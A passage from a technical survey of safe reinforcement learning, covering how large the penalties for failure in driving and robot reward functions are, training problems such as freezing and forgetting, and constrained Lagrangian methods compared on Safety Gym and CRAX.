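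For individual reward functions from 2025 and 2026, the indifference calculation gives results much like those in the survey. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), a car earns 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If idling earns 0 and only these terms count, driving scores better than idling until the chance of hitting a vehicle reaches 25 ÷ 35, or 71%. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the figure is 63%. These percentages describe only the reward, and a training method that also limits a separate cost can be stricter.

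*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the stretch scores −5 and earns no future reward. If driving at normal speed earns 1 point per tenth of a second, a clean stretch is worth about 27.5 points after discounting. Driving then scores better than standing still until the chance of a collision reaches about 85% per stretch. This calculation leaves out the further penalties that the method applies during training for leaving the range of recorded behaviour.

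The indifference point can also hide a risk if the episode continues after a crash. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), an agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, but can keep driving afterwards. An agent that crashes once and never reaches its goal scores −0.75, so the function passes the parking check. But an agent that hits one car and then reaches its goal scores +0.25, which is better than staying put. On average, the function accepts up to 1.33 collisions per completed trip.

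Some designers set a low penalty for failure on purpose. To get a varied population of simulated drivers, Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave each one a collision weight C drawn at random between 0 and 1. The penalty for a collision is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second, and each waypoint earns 0.25 points. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C at 0.1 loses 0.2 points for a collision, less than it earns at the next waypoint. A driver with C at 1 loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints.

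*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also draws the weight at random, but from a wider range. A collision at 10 metres per second deducts between 1 and 4 points, and reaching the goal earns 1. Counting only those two terms, the indifference point ranges from 50% for the most reckless driver to 20% for the most careful. Reckless drivers can be useful in simulated traffic that another agent has to learn to avoid. But the check matters for the settings a designer would use in a real car, and even the strictest setting here would fail it.

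These functions show that lenient penalties still appear in published work, but they are not a representative sample, so they do not show how common such penalties are.

Measured collision rates don't show how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile, so this still has to be calculated. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), agents trained with three versions of a reward function had collision rates between 38.8% and 62.7% in the denser of two traffic settings. A larger penalty addresses such crashes only if they happen because the reward makes the risk worthwhile, and the agents may instead have failed to learn to avoid crashes that the reward already discourages.

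### Reward functions written by language models

Designers increasingly use language models to write reward functions from task descriptions. Recent audits have found faults in these functions, but have not examined how heavily the functions penalise failure.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3 to write reward functions and compared each with a reference function for the same task. They used a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) of how closely two rankings of the same outcomes agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

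In a task of controlling a fleet of cars on a highway, the functions Gemini generated scored 0.27 when it was given a realistic description of the goals, but only 0.17 when the description was a detailed one written by a model that had seen the reference code. When the reference simply rewarded average speed, the functions generated from the detailed description scored a perfect 1.

The reference function penalises collisions only lightly, so the low scores do not show that the generated functions were unsafe. It gives a collision 0 points, the same as a step on which all traffic stands still. It also deducts points for hard acceleration or braking, with no lower limit, so a step of hard enough emergency braking scores worse than a collision. A generated function that penalised crashes heavily could therefore score lower because it is safer. In the same study, the reference function for giving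 insulin to a diabetic patient deducts 10 trillion points if the patient dies. One version also deducts 0.32 points per unit of insulin, so using 100 fewer units would offset an added risk of death of only about 3 in a trillion.

A reward function can also get a high score despite a dangerous error. Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a safe trip is worth 10 points, idling 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 4 points, so the function ranks it above a parked car. Suppose a person ranks the parked car higher but otherwise ranks the four outcomes (a safe trip, the risky car, the parked car and a crash) in the same order. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67, even though they disagree on whether the risky car should be driven at all.

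In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined generated code for grid worlds and simulated robots and found two main faults. In one, which they call reward flooding, bonuses for intermediate steps pile up without the agent completing the task. In the other, the code misreads the information the task supplies. Flooding can weaken the effect of a penalty for failure. If bonuses add up to 1,000 points, a penalty of 10 hardly matters unless failure also ends the episode and stops the bonuses.

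Their tasks included a small grid with lava to avoid. Agents trained with a reward function the model wrote in one attempt succeeded in 38% of episodes, compared with 64% for agents that received only the task's own reward. Results varied widely between training runs, and success rates do not measure how much risk each function accepted.

Evidence from driving is mixed. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) sorted 200 generated reward functions for a racing game by their components, and collision avoidance and penalties for leaving the track were among the ten most common. This does not show that the penalties were large enough, and a racing game does not have to meet road safety standards. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), small language models adjusted the rewards of a simulated highway driver. The resulting agents favoured avoiding collisions over driving efficiently,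 even though the models were prompted to maintain efficient speeds. Language models therefore do not always penalise failure too little, and a designer has to calculate the indifference point for each function the models produce.

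## Training with a large penalty

An optimal agent behaves the same whether the failure penalty is just above the threshold or a thousand times larger, but a learning agent may not. The learning agent estimates the value of its actions from a limited number of attempts, and the size of the penalty affects those estimates. A penalty that is large enough in theory can still produce an agent that fails, or one that avoids failure by abandoning the task.

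### The agent has to fail first

A penalty has no effect until the agent receives it. Dalal et al. (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that an agent must break a limit often enough for the penalty's effect to propagate back to the actions that led to the violation.

Suppose a robot makes a mistake near a ledge and falls three steps later. Its learning method updates each state once per visit, moving the state's value a tenth of the way towards the target. The first fall lowers the value of the last state before the drop by a tenth of the penalty. The second fall passes a tenth of that change back to the state before, and the third lowers the value of the state where the robot made the mistake by about a thousandth of the penalty. That is 0.1 points if the penalty is 100 and 100 points if it is 100,000. A larger penalty makes the change in that state's value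 easier to detect, but the change still takes three falls to appear.

Methods that replay stored steps, or pass a reward back several steps at once, need fewer falls, but they still need some. An agent may have to learn about each kind of failure separately. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) count four kinds in Cart Pole: the pole can fall to either side, and the cart can run off either end. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. It typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times.

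In the training curves, failures accumulate quickly at the start, whatever the size of the penalty. The first few falls may break a physical robot.

### Agents that stop trying

A strict penalty can make it correct for an unskilled agent to stop attempting the task, as with the car that stays parked. If reaching the goal earns 10 points, staying put earns nothing and a failure loses P points, an attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above

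P ÷ (P + 10)

To break even, the agent has to succeed half the time when the penalty P is 10 and 99% of the time when P is 1,000. An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts therefore gains by continuing when P is 10, but loses 394 points per attempt on average when P is 1,000.

The agent may also stop because it overestimates the danger. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small island without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. They used four maps with different water, starting points and goals, so the agent couldn't memorise one route. After its early failures, the network gave low values to actions everywhere on the island, even far from the water. The agent ended up avoiding the water but rarely reaching the goal, because it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the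 start until the 100-step limit.

In this situation, episodes run to the time limit and the task reward stays flat, which are signs of trouble. Training looks successful on the failure curve alone, because failures drop to almost zero.

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, found a similar result with a simulated car that had to reach a corner of a square without entering a circular zone in the middle. With no safety measures, the car's average return was 46.4, but only 1.7% of episodes were safe. With a large penalty for unsafe states, every episode was safe, but the average return was −2.1. This car drives at a constant speed, so it cannot freeze, but it can steer safely without making much progress. Part of the drop in return is due to the task, because the shortest route runs through the forbidden zone and any safe policy has to go round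 it.

A robot may stay in place for reasons other than the failure penalty. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) often turned on the spot until its time ran out, even though running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision. Discounting may have contributed by shrinking a penalty that was many steps away. The designers added another penalty for staying in nearly the same place for more than three steps.

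### A penalty ten times too large

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, tested penalties below and above a calculated threshold. Three agents had to cover three landmarks as quickly as possible without coming within 0.3 units of each other. Covering the landmarks earned 10 points, and a collision ended the episode. By their calculation, any penalty above about 12.5 gives the same optimal policy as the original problem.

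Agents were trained with penalties of 1.25, 12.5 and 125, using three random seeds. The smallest penalty led to more collisions. The largest prevented collisions, but the agents more often failed to cover the landmarks and took longer when they succeeded. In a second task, where the aim was to use as few moves as possible, a penalty of 105 led to more moves than one of 10.5. In theory, the larger penalty should have made no difference in either task.

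The agents had learned to cover the landmarks before the penalty was introduced, so unfamiliarity with the task does not explain the result. However, they had learned without any rule about collisions, so they had to change a policy that ignored collisions.

An earlier comparison supports the same trade-off. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied the penalty for each unsafe step in a pole-balancing task that limited the pole's angle and speed of rotation. They present the results as evidence that the penalty is hard to tune, because a small one may not make the agent careful, while an excessive one can make it too cautious to explore.

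### One failure in a thousand episodes

Large penalties also make learning noisier. The table compares two penalties for an agent that fails in one episode out of 1,000, ignoring any variation in the task reward.

| | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per episode | 0.1 | 100 |
| Standard deviation per episode | 3.2 | 3,160 |
| Typical error in the average over 1,000 episodes | 0.1 | 100 |
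| Episodes needed for a typical error of 0.1 points | 1,000 | 1 billion |

The standard deviation is the penalty multiplied by √(0.001 × 0.999). A batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of one and a 26% chance of more. With the larger penalty, the estimated loss therefore jumps between 0, 100, 200 and sometimes more from batch to batch, even if the policy stays the same. A 1-point improvement in task reward can't be seen against this noise.

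The larger penalty gives the agent no more information about how often it fails. In both columns, the error over 1,000 episodes is about as large as the average loss. Multiplying the penalty by 1,000 makes that error much larger relative to everything else the agent has to learn.

The noise affects the policy through its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. In the simplest methods, each episode contributes to the gradient in proportion to its return. If successful episodes earn 10 points each, 999 of them total 9,990. A single failure with a penalty of 100 offsets about 1% of that total. A penalty of 100,000 is about ten times the total, so the failure dominates the update, which discourages every action in the failed episode, including the sensible ones.

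The value function has the same problem. Training usually minimises the squared error of its predictions, so each example changes the network in proportion to its error. If 999 examples have an error of 1 point and one failure has an error of 100,000, the failure has about a hundred times as much influence as the rest combined. In the training curves, value error stays steady for long periods and then jumps, and task reward often drops afterwards. Runs with different random seeds can end with very different results, depending on when their failures happened.

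Many programs divide rewards by their standard deviation. In the example above, this turns either penalty into about 32, so the jumps become manageable. But 1 point of task reward becomes 0.32 with the smaller penalty and only 0.0003 with the larger. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of penalty to task reward, so an agent with the larger penalty can hardly detect progress on its task. Capping the penalty would make that progress easier to detect, but it would also change how much risk is worth taking under the reward function.

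Another approach keeps the penalty out of the reward's value function. Zhang and colleagues train one network to predict reward and another to predict future cost. When they update the policy, they subtract

κ × max(0, predicted cost − limit)

where κ is the size of the penalty. This term is zero as long as the predicted cost is within the limit, and κ never enters the targets of either value network. In their speed-limit task, the learning curves were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of κ. A designer can also let the training method adjust such a multiplier automatically, as Lagrangian methods do.

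### A boundary that the network blurs

In many tasks, the true value drops sharply at the boundary between viable and unviable states. A neural network tends to smooth out this drop because its estimate for one state affects its estimates for similar states.

Suppose a viable state is worth 50 points, the unviable state next to it is worth −P, and the network's estimate for the viable state is 95% its own value and 5% its neighbour's. If P is 100, the estimate is 42.5, which is close enough. If P is 10,000, the estimate is about −450, so the agent avoids a safe state. If the agent can reach the goal only through such states, as on a narrow bridge, it may never get there.

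Discounting can cause the opposite error. If failure comes long after the last chance to avoid it, the discounted penalty at the boundary of the viable states can be so small that ordinary estimation error hides it, and the agent enters unviable states. The training curves differ between the two cases. A penalty that is too large produces wide detours and low reward, while one shrunk by discounting produces failures that become unavoidable long before the agent falls.

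Sue and colleagues counter the discounting by making the penalty grow with time. They train a separate value function on safety alone, with a penalty of

1 ÷ (γᵗ × (1 − γ))

for becoming unsafe at step t. With γ at 0.99, this is 100 at the start of an episode, 273 at step 100 and about 15,000 at step 500. In theory, every viable state then has a positive value and every unviable one a negative value. But the size of the penalty becomes a problem again in long episodes, so they limit episode length to keep it bounded. The learned values were also not accurate enough to use zero as the dividing line. They had to raise it to about 67 for the simulated car and to 90 for a real soft robotic limb.

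Giving the network a direct measure of its distance from danger can help. Mani and colleagues gave a DQN agent each square's distance from the nearest water as an extra input. The DQN then assigned low values to squares beside the water and high values to those three steps away, and it learned to reach the goal. Most tasks provide no such measurement, so the researchers also trained a second network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state. With this prediction added to their input, several existing methods failed less during training and learned faster in tasks that included driving and turning a pen in a robotic hand.

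### Forgetting what failure looks like

As an agent learns to avoid failures, they can gradually disappear from its training data. If a program stores the last million steps and draws 256 of them for each update, an agent that falls every 1,000 steps will have a fall in about one update in four. If it falls every 100,000 steps, only about one update in 390 will include one. After a million steps without a fall, the store contains none. The network keeps changing, however, and its estimates for dangerous actions can drift upwards because the data no longer includes falls to correct them.

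Lipton and colleagues built a simple task to show this. A player stands on a slope that runs from 0 to 1 and can move 0.01 to the left or right, with some random error. The reward for each step is the player's height, so the player earns more reward near the top, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it.

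A DQN quickly learned something close to this policy. As training continued, it alternated between that policy and one that always moved right, over the edge. In every run, the rate of falls eventually became constant despite further training. Cart Pole showed the same pattern. In both tasks, failing led only to the loss of future rewards. The experiments therefore show that networks can forget failures, but they did not test how a larger penalty would affect forgetting. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer of 128 units, and networks trained with newer methods may forget at different rates.

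Forgetting appears in a training curve as failures that resume after a long safe period, although neither the task nor the reward has changed. If the penalty is very large, each of these failures also causes a jump in value error.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, uses a second network to predict how likely a state is to lead to failure within a set number of steps. The program stores the states that came just before each failure in one list and safe states in another, and trains the second network on equal numbers from both, however rare failures have become. It subtracts a multiple of the predicted danger from the agent's learning target. This penalises the agent for approaching failure without it having to fail again.

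On the slope, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. On Cart Pole, some survived for millions of steps after only a few hundred failures. In Seaquest, an Atari game, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than agents without it but lost lives at a similar rate.

The length of the warning was important. In unsuccessful Cart Pole runs, the danger network gave warning only in the last five steps, when it was too late to stop the pole falling. In successful runs, it often gave intermediate warnings earlier. Lipton and colleagues therefore counted the last 20 steps as dangerous. Early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, which made every state look dangerous, so the researchers introduced the fear penalty gradually over a million steps.

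A simpler remedy is to draw stored failures more often than other steps. Lipton and colleagues found that this did no better than the ordinary DQN. Drawing failures more often can also distort the estimated risk. If an action fails once in 1,000 attempts and the program draws failures 100 times as often as successes, the action appears to fail about 9% of the time. With a penalty of 100, the action's expected loss rises from 0.1 to about 9 points, which could make the agent freeze. Giving each extra failure a smaller weight corrects the average, but then the failures have no more total influence than before.

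### Raising the penalty in stages

The break-even calculation for an attempt also shows how quickly a designer can raise the penalty. If success earns 10 points and the agent succeeds with probability s, attempting the task remains worthwhile as long as the penalty is below

10 × s ÷ (1 − s)

This allows a penalty of 10 when the agent succeeds 50% of the time, 90 at 90% and 990 at 99%. A penalty that rises with the success rate can therefore become very large without ever making it better for the agent to stay put. Knox and colleagues suggested this kind of schedule for driving but did not test it.

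Ni and colleagues tested a related schedule. Their agents trained for 30 million steps with no rule about collisions. The penalty then went straight to 12.5, but at first it applied only when two agents came within 0.25 units of each other. After another 20 million steps, this distance increased to its final value of 0.3. The resulting agents did better on collisions, coverage and speed than agents trained with an existing reward design. The two designs also differed in their rewards and their rules for ending an episode, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stages contributed.

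Each increase in the penalty makes the existing value estimates out of date. Programs that reuse old experience also store rewards calculated with the old penalty. A designer can deal with this by recording each failure, recalculating the reward when the program reuses that experience, and raising the penalty in small steps.

Staging the penalty makes training less safe, because the penalty is mild when the agent fails most often. That is acceptable in a simulator but rarely on a real robot. Staging also doesn't eliminate noise in the returns. If an agent succeeds in 99.9% of episodes under a penalty of 9,000, failures alone still give its return per episode a standard deviation of about 285 points.

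### Penalising nearness to danger

A penalty that applies only on contact gives the agent no reason to keep its distance from obstacles. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to reach past two pillars. The arm could not observe the pillars, which drifted slightly around fixed positions, but it could learn those positions by trial and error.

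When penalised only for collisions, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars. This worked while the pillars had the 30-millimetre radius used in training. When Hao widened them to 55 millimetres, fewer than 10% of attempts reached the goal without a collision.

Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The reason is that a near miss of 1 millimetre and one of 50 millimetres score the same under such a penalty, whatever its size. Hao's alternative was a penalty that begins 80 millimetres from the surface and increases with

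((80 − distance) ÷ 80)²

This is 0.16 at 48 millimetres, about 0.77 at 10 millimetres and 1 at the surface. Arms trained with it kept at least 47.9 millimetres away and succeeded in more than 88% of attempts at every pillar size tested. Their paths were about 19% longer. The margin does not adapt to the obstacle, so it would not be enough if a pillar grew by much more than 48 millimetres.

Dalal and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They gave agents a penalty whenever they came within a margin of a boundary, and tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23 in each of four tasks. In two tasks the agent moved a ball inside a region one unit wide, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. They did not vary the size of the penalty, which was 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship. No margin prevented violations, the best margin differed from task to task, and wider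 margins were not consistently safer.

Dalal and colleagues' penalty was the same everywhere inside the margin, so an agent already there gained nothing by moving slightly further from the wall. Hao's penalty shrinks with every millimetre the agent moves away, which may explain part of the difference in results. The studies also used different measures, as Dalal and colleagues counted violations throughout training, while Hao measured the success rates of finished policies.

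The spaceship tasks also show how such a penalty can backfire. Reaching the target earned 1,000 points, and each step near a wall lost 1,000. Touching the wall ended the episode. A ship that needed five steps to get clear of the wall would lose 5,000 points, but it could stop the losses at once by crashing. Dalal and colleagues report that the penalty made these agents worse and led to very negative returns, although they did not test whether the incentive to crash was the cause.

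### Starting from a competent policy

An agent that can already do the task safely is less likely to freeze and has fewer failures to learn from. Such an agent is usually trained first in a simulator. A separate controller can also protect an agent while it learns.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gives control to a recovery controller whenever a walking robot's height or tilt moves too far from its normal upright posture. The controller brings the robot back, and the learning agent takes over again. The permitted range widens during training, so the agent gradually handles more of the difficult states itself.

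Some of the actions in each episode came from the recovery controller, but standard training would treat them as the agent's own. Daneshmand and colleagues count the whole episode's reward but adjust the policy only for the actions the agent chose. They also train the agent to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only when the recovery succeeded.

In simulation, with ten random seeds for each robot, their agents fell less often during training than agents trained by a standard method, by a factor of 255 on Half Cheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on the four-legged Unitree Go1. Their final rewards were at least as high. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, but every run still reached the target score. No run of the five competing methods reached it.

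These counts leave out the falls that happened while the recovery controller was learning, so the method still depends on learning from failures. Daneshmand and colleagues trained that controller beforehand in simulation and expect it to remain active when the robot is in use. The method therefore suits a designer who already has a controller that can keep the robot from falling.

### Correcting actions before execution

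Dalal and colleagues compared their best penalty margins with a *safety layer*, a calculation that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. For each limit, a small network predicts how the action will change the quantity concerned, such as the distance to a wall:

next value ≈ present value + g × action

The network learns g, the effect of the action in the current state, from 1,000 episodes of random actions. If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the value within it. For instance, a ball at 0.85 must not go past 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 before the next decision. If the agent chooses a velocity of 1, the ball would reach 0.95, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5.

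With the safety layer, the agents broke no limits in any of the ten runs on each of the four tasks. They also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks they were the only ones to learn a good policy, because they no longer hit a wall before they could find the target. This result excludes the random episodes used to train the layer, which ended whenever the agent broke a limit.

The method was less reliable in later tests. Zhang and colleagues tried it on six tasks, including driving and flying a drone along a path. At the end of training, agents with the safety layer were still unsafe on 2.6% to 18.8% of steps, compared with 3.8% to 95.3% for agents with no safety measures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the linear prediction and to the layer looking only one step ahead, which is too late for a vehicle that needs several steps to brake. Their version also had less information,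 because it learned from a signal that was 1 on unsafe steps and 0 otherwise, whereas Dalal and colleagues' layer could measure the distance to each wall.

Predicting cost further ahead improved results, especially when combined with a penalty. In the speed-limit task, an agent trained on the ordinary objective, with its actions corrected only after training, was unsafe on 38.9% of steps. An agent trained with a penalty but without correction was unsafe on 5.1% of steps, and one with both was unsafe on 0.6%. Each decision took about five times as long to compute, though the agent could still make 400 decisions a second.

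Sue and colleagues also look beyond the next step. Their filter uses the safety value function to check whether an action leads towards an unviable state and, if so, replaces that action with the safest one available. In the task with the circular forbidden zone, the filtered car was safe in every episode and averaged 7.1 points, compared with −2.1 for the car trained with a large penalty. Even a policy that chose actions at random stayed safe with the filter. But the filter doesn't take the task into account, and they warn that it can block progress altogether when the safe action always leads away from the goal.

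Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, label the critical mistake itself, which comes before the collision. After an agent takes an action, a second policy tries to keep it from failing for a set number of steps. The action counts as acceptable if the second policy succeeds, and as one to avoid if it fails in several attempts. A network learns from these labels which actions to rule out in each state. The labels depend on how good the second policy is, and few exist early in training. Pham and colleagues therefore apply the restrictions only some of the time at first, so the agent can still fail while it learns.

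### Diagnosing a training run

The signs below are visible only if the program records failures, task reward without the penalty, episode length and value error as separate curves.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Failures mount up early, whatever the penalty | The agent has to fail before it can learn | Train in simulation first, or add a recovery controller or action correction |
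| Almost no failures, but episodes run to the time limit and task reward stays flat | The agent has stopped trying | Lower the penalty and raise it with the success rate, or start from a competent policy |
| Quiet periods with sudden jumps in value error, and large differences between seeds | Failures are rare and the penalty is huge | Reduce the penalty, use larger batches, or predict cost separately from reward |
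| Wide detours around states that are safe | The network has spread the penalty to viable states | Reduce the penalty, or add distance to danger to the agent's input |
| Failures that begin many steps before the fall | Discounting has shrunk the penalty | Raise the discount factor, or penalise an earlier reliable sign of failure |
| Failures return after a long safe period | The network has forgotten them | Keep examples of danger and train a separate danger predictor on them |
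| A steady failure rate with high task reward | The reward function may make the risk worthwhile | Recalculate the penalty threshold and the indifference point |

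## Choosing between a fixed penalty and a limit on cost

A designer who fixes a penalty decides how much reward a failure cancels, and finds out only after training how often the agent fails. The *constrained problem* reverses this. The designer decides how much failure is acceptable, and the training method works out the penalty:

maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, such as the 25 units per episode that CRAX allows.

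The limit applies only to cost, so it does not depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every task reward by ten, a fixed penalty of 100 has only a tenth of its former weight relative to those rewards, but the solution to the constrained problem stays the same.

### How a Lagrangian method finds the price

Lagrangian methods put a price λ on each unit of cost. The agent trains on

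reward − λ × cost

After each round of training, the program compares the average cost with the limit and adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (average cost − d)

The penalty weight λ rises while cost is above the limit and falls while cost is below it, but never goes below zero. η sets how quickly λ changes.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues start λ at 0, set η to 3 and measure both cost and limit per step. Suppose a robot has a cost of 100 in a 1,000-step episode and the limit is 25. The first update raises λ by 3 × (0.1 − 0.025) = 0.225. This is enough to make a shortcut through a hazard not worth taking if it earns 0.2 points per unit of cost. If it earns 1 point per unit, λ needs five such updates to outweigh it.

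OpenAI argued for a limit on cost in 2019 with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may be profitable if trips pay well enough. A designer can more easily name an acceptable collision rate than choose the right fine, and the training method can then raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

The right fine is hard to guess. Suppose each trip pays $20, and reckless driving adds two trips a day and one collision every ten days. The extra trips bring in $400 per extra collision, so the fine must be above $400 to deter reckless driving. If the fare rises to $30, the fine must be above $600. The designer would need to know in advance how much the car can gain by driving recklessly, which depends on skills it has not yet learned.

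*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, points out that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. It also argues that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further makes no meaningful difference. A cost limit can express this, whereas a fixed penalty gives the agent the same incentive to avoid each unit of cost, however few remain.

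### A risk level that no fixed penalty selects

In some constrained problems, no fixed penalty can replace the limit. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can either stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 point and leads to failure on the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.1, so a failure one step away counts as 0.1. The allowed risk, discounted in the same way, is 0.01.

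If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1 × θ. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the risky action with probability 0.1.

Now replace the limit with a penalty of p. The risky action is worth 1 − 0.1 × p and staying is worth 0, which gives three cases:

- If p is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risky action.
- If p is above 10, it does best by never taking it.
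- If p is exactly 10, both actions are worth 0, so every mixture of them scores the same.

Only a penalty of 10 makes the right policy optimal, but under that penalty a policy that is certain to fail is also optimal. The required penalty also does not change with the allowed risk. If the allowed risk were 0.05, the best policy would take the risky action half the time, but the penalty needed to make it optimal would still be 10.

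This happens because an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. A limit above zero may instead require a mixture of actions. A fixed penalty can make a mixture optimal only by making the actions equally good, and then every other mixture of them is optimal too.

A Lagrangian method can have trouble here too. Training makes the risky action more likely when λ is below 10 and less likely when λ is above 10, so the action's probability can swing around 0.1 without settling.

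The example treats the decision as a single choice. If the agent faced the same choice on every step, the allowed probability would be about 0.09 and the matching penalty would still be 10. The agent would certainly fail eventually, but it would stay within the limit because discounting makes later failures count for little. How strict a published limit is therefore depends on whether it applies to discounted or undiscounted cost. Ray et al. and Tomilin et al. both report undiscounted cost.

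When the allowed risk is zero, these difficulties disappear. Any policy that ever takes the risky action breaks the limit, so mixing actions has no benefit, and every penalty above 10 leads to the right policy. More generally, the problem becomes an ordinary one restricted to the viability kernel, which is why Massiani and colleagues' penalty threshold works in this case. They leave open whether it still works when a neural network represents the policy.

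### Constrained methods in Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty weight to the standard training methods PPO and TRPO, on 18 Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty weight at every update. The table gives averages relative to ordinary PPO. Excess cost is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

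| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but reduced the reward by at least two thirds. They earned almost no reward with the four-legged robot, although ordinary PPO and TRPO could control it. Ray and colleagues used only three training runs per task and tuned the methods by hand.

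This comparison cannot show whether a limit works better than a fixed penalty. Ordinary PPO and TRPO received no information about cost, so no agent in the study trained with a fixed penalty.

### A fixed price and six constrained methods in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues did include a fixed penalty in their PPOCost method, which subtracts 1 point of reward for each unit of cost. They compared it with six constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each combination. A policy again counts as safe if its cost is below 25.

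In the table, a method wins a task if it earns the most reward of all the safe methods. The last column shows how far each method's average cost exceeded 25 in its worst task.

| Method | How it treats cost | Safe, out of 24 | Wins | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 | 1,220 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed price | 12 | 1 | 393 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts the price by the Lagrangian method | 23 | 2 | 0.3 |
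| PPOPID | Same, but the price also responds to the current excess and its trend | 19 | 1 | 1.5 |
| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much of its cost allowance is left | 6 | 1 | 456 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is above the limit | 17 | 8 | 4.0 |
| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can change the policy, while bounding cost | 20 | 6 | 7.5 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 14 | 3 | 11.3 |

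The count of safe tasks exaggerates some differences, because constrained methods target the limit and often land just above or below it. PPOPID was unsafe in five tasks, exceeding the limit by at most 1.5 units, while PPOCost was unsafe in twelve, exceeding it by 9 to 393 units.

A single fixed penalty did not suit every task, a difficulty OpenAI had already described. In Velocity, where a humanoid has to obey a speed limit, PPOCost's average cost was 1.5 or less at every level, far below the limit on cost. In Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, PPOCost's average cost was between 151 and 418.

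Tomilin and colleagues varied the safety settings of five constrained methods but tested PPOCost with only one penalty weight, so their results do not show how a weight tuned to each task would compare. Even without tuning, PPOCost sometimes did well. At the hardest level of Pathway, it earned more than twice as much reward as any other safe method, with a cost of only 8.9.

An algorithm can also be safe in many tasks because it achieves little. PPOLag was safe in the most tasks, but it earned no reward at the hardest level of Lift. At the hardest level of Goal, it earned 7 points, while P3O earned 56 and also stayed within the limit.

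The rewards depend heavily on tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues limited each PPO update to a smaller change in the policy, PPOLag's reward in the easiest version of Push rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just below 25. CRAX therefore provides stronger evidence that Lagrangian methods closely meet the cost limit across different settings than that any one method earns the most reward.

### Training for no violations

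*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that a limit above zero is wrong for tasks in which any violation would be catastrophic. The paper sets the limit to zero and measures the share of episodes with no violations.

SB-TRPO addresses a weakness of CPO, which ignores reward whenever the policy breaks the limit and makes the largest possible reduction in cost. Suppose an agent can earn a reward only by passing through a junction where one action is dangerous and another is safe. CPO may learn to avoid the junction because this lowers the cost fastest. SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction, 75% in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward, so the agent can still learn the safe action at the junction.

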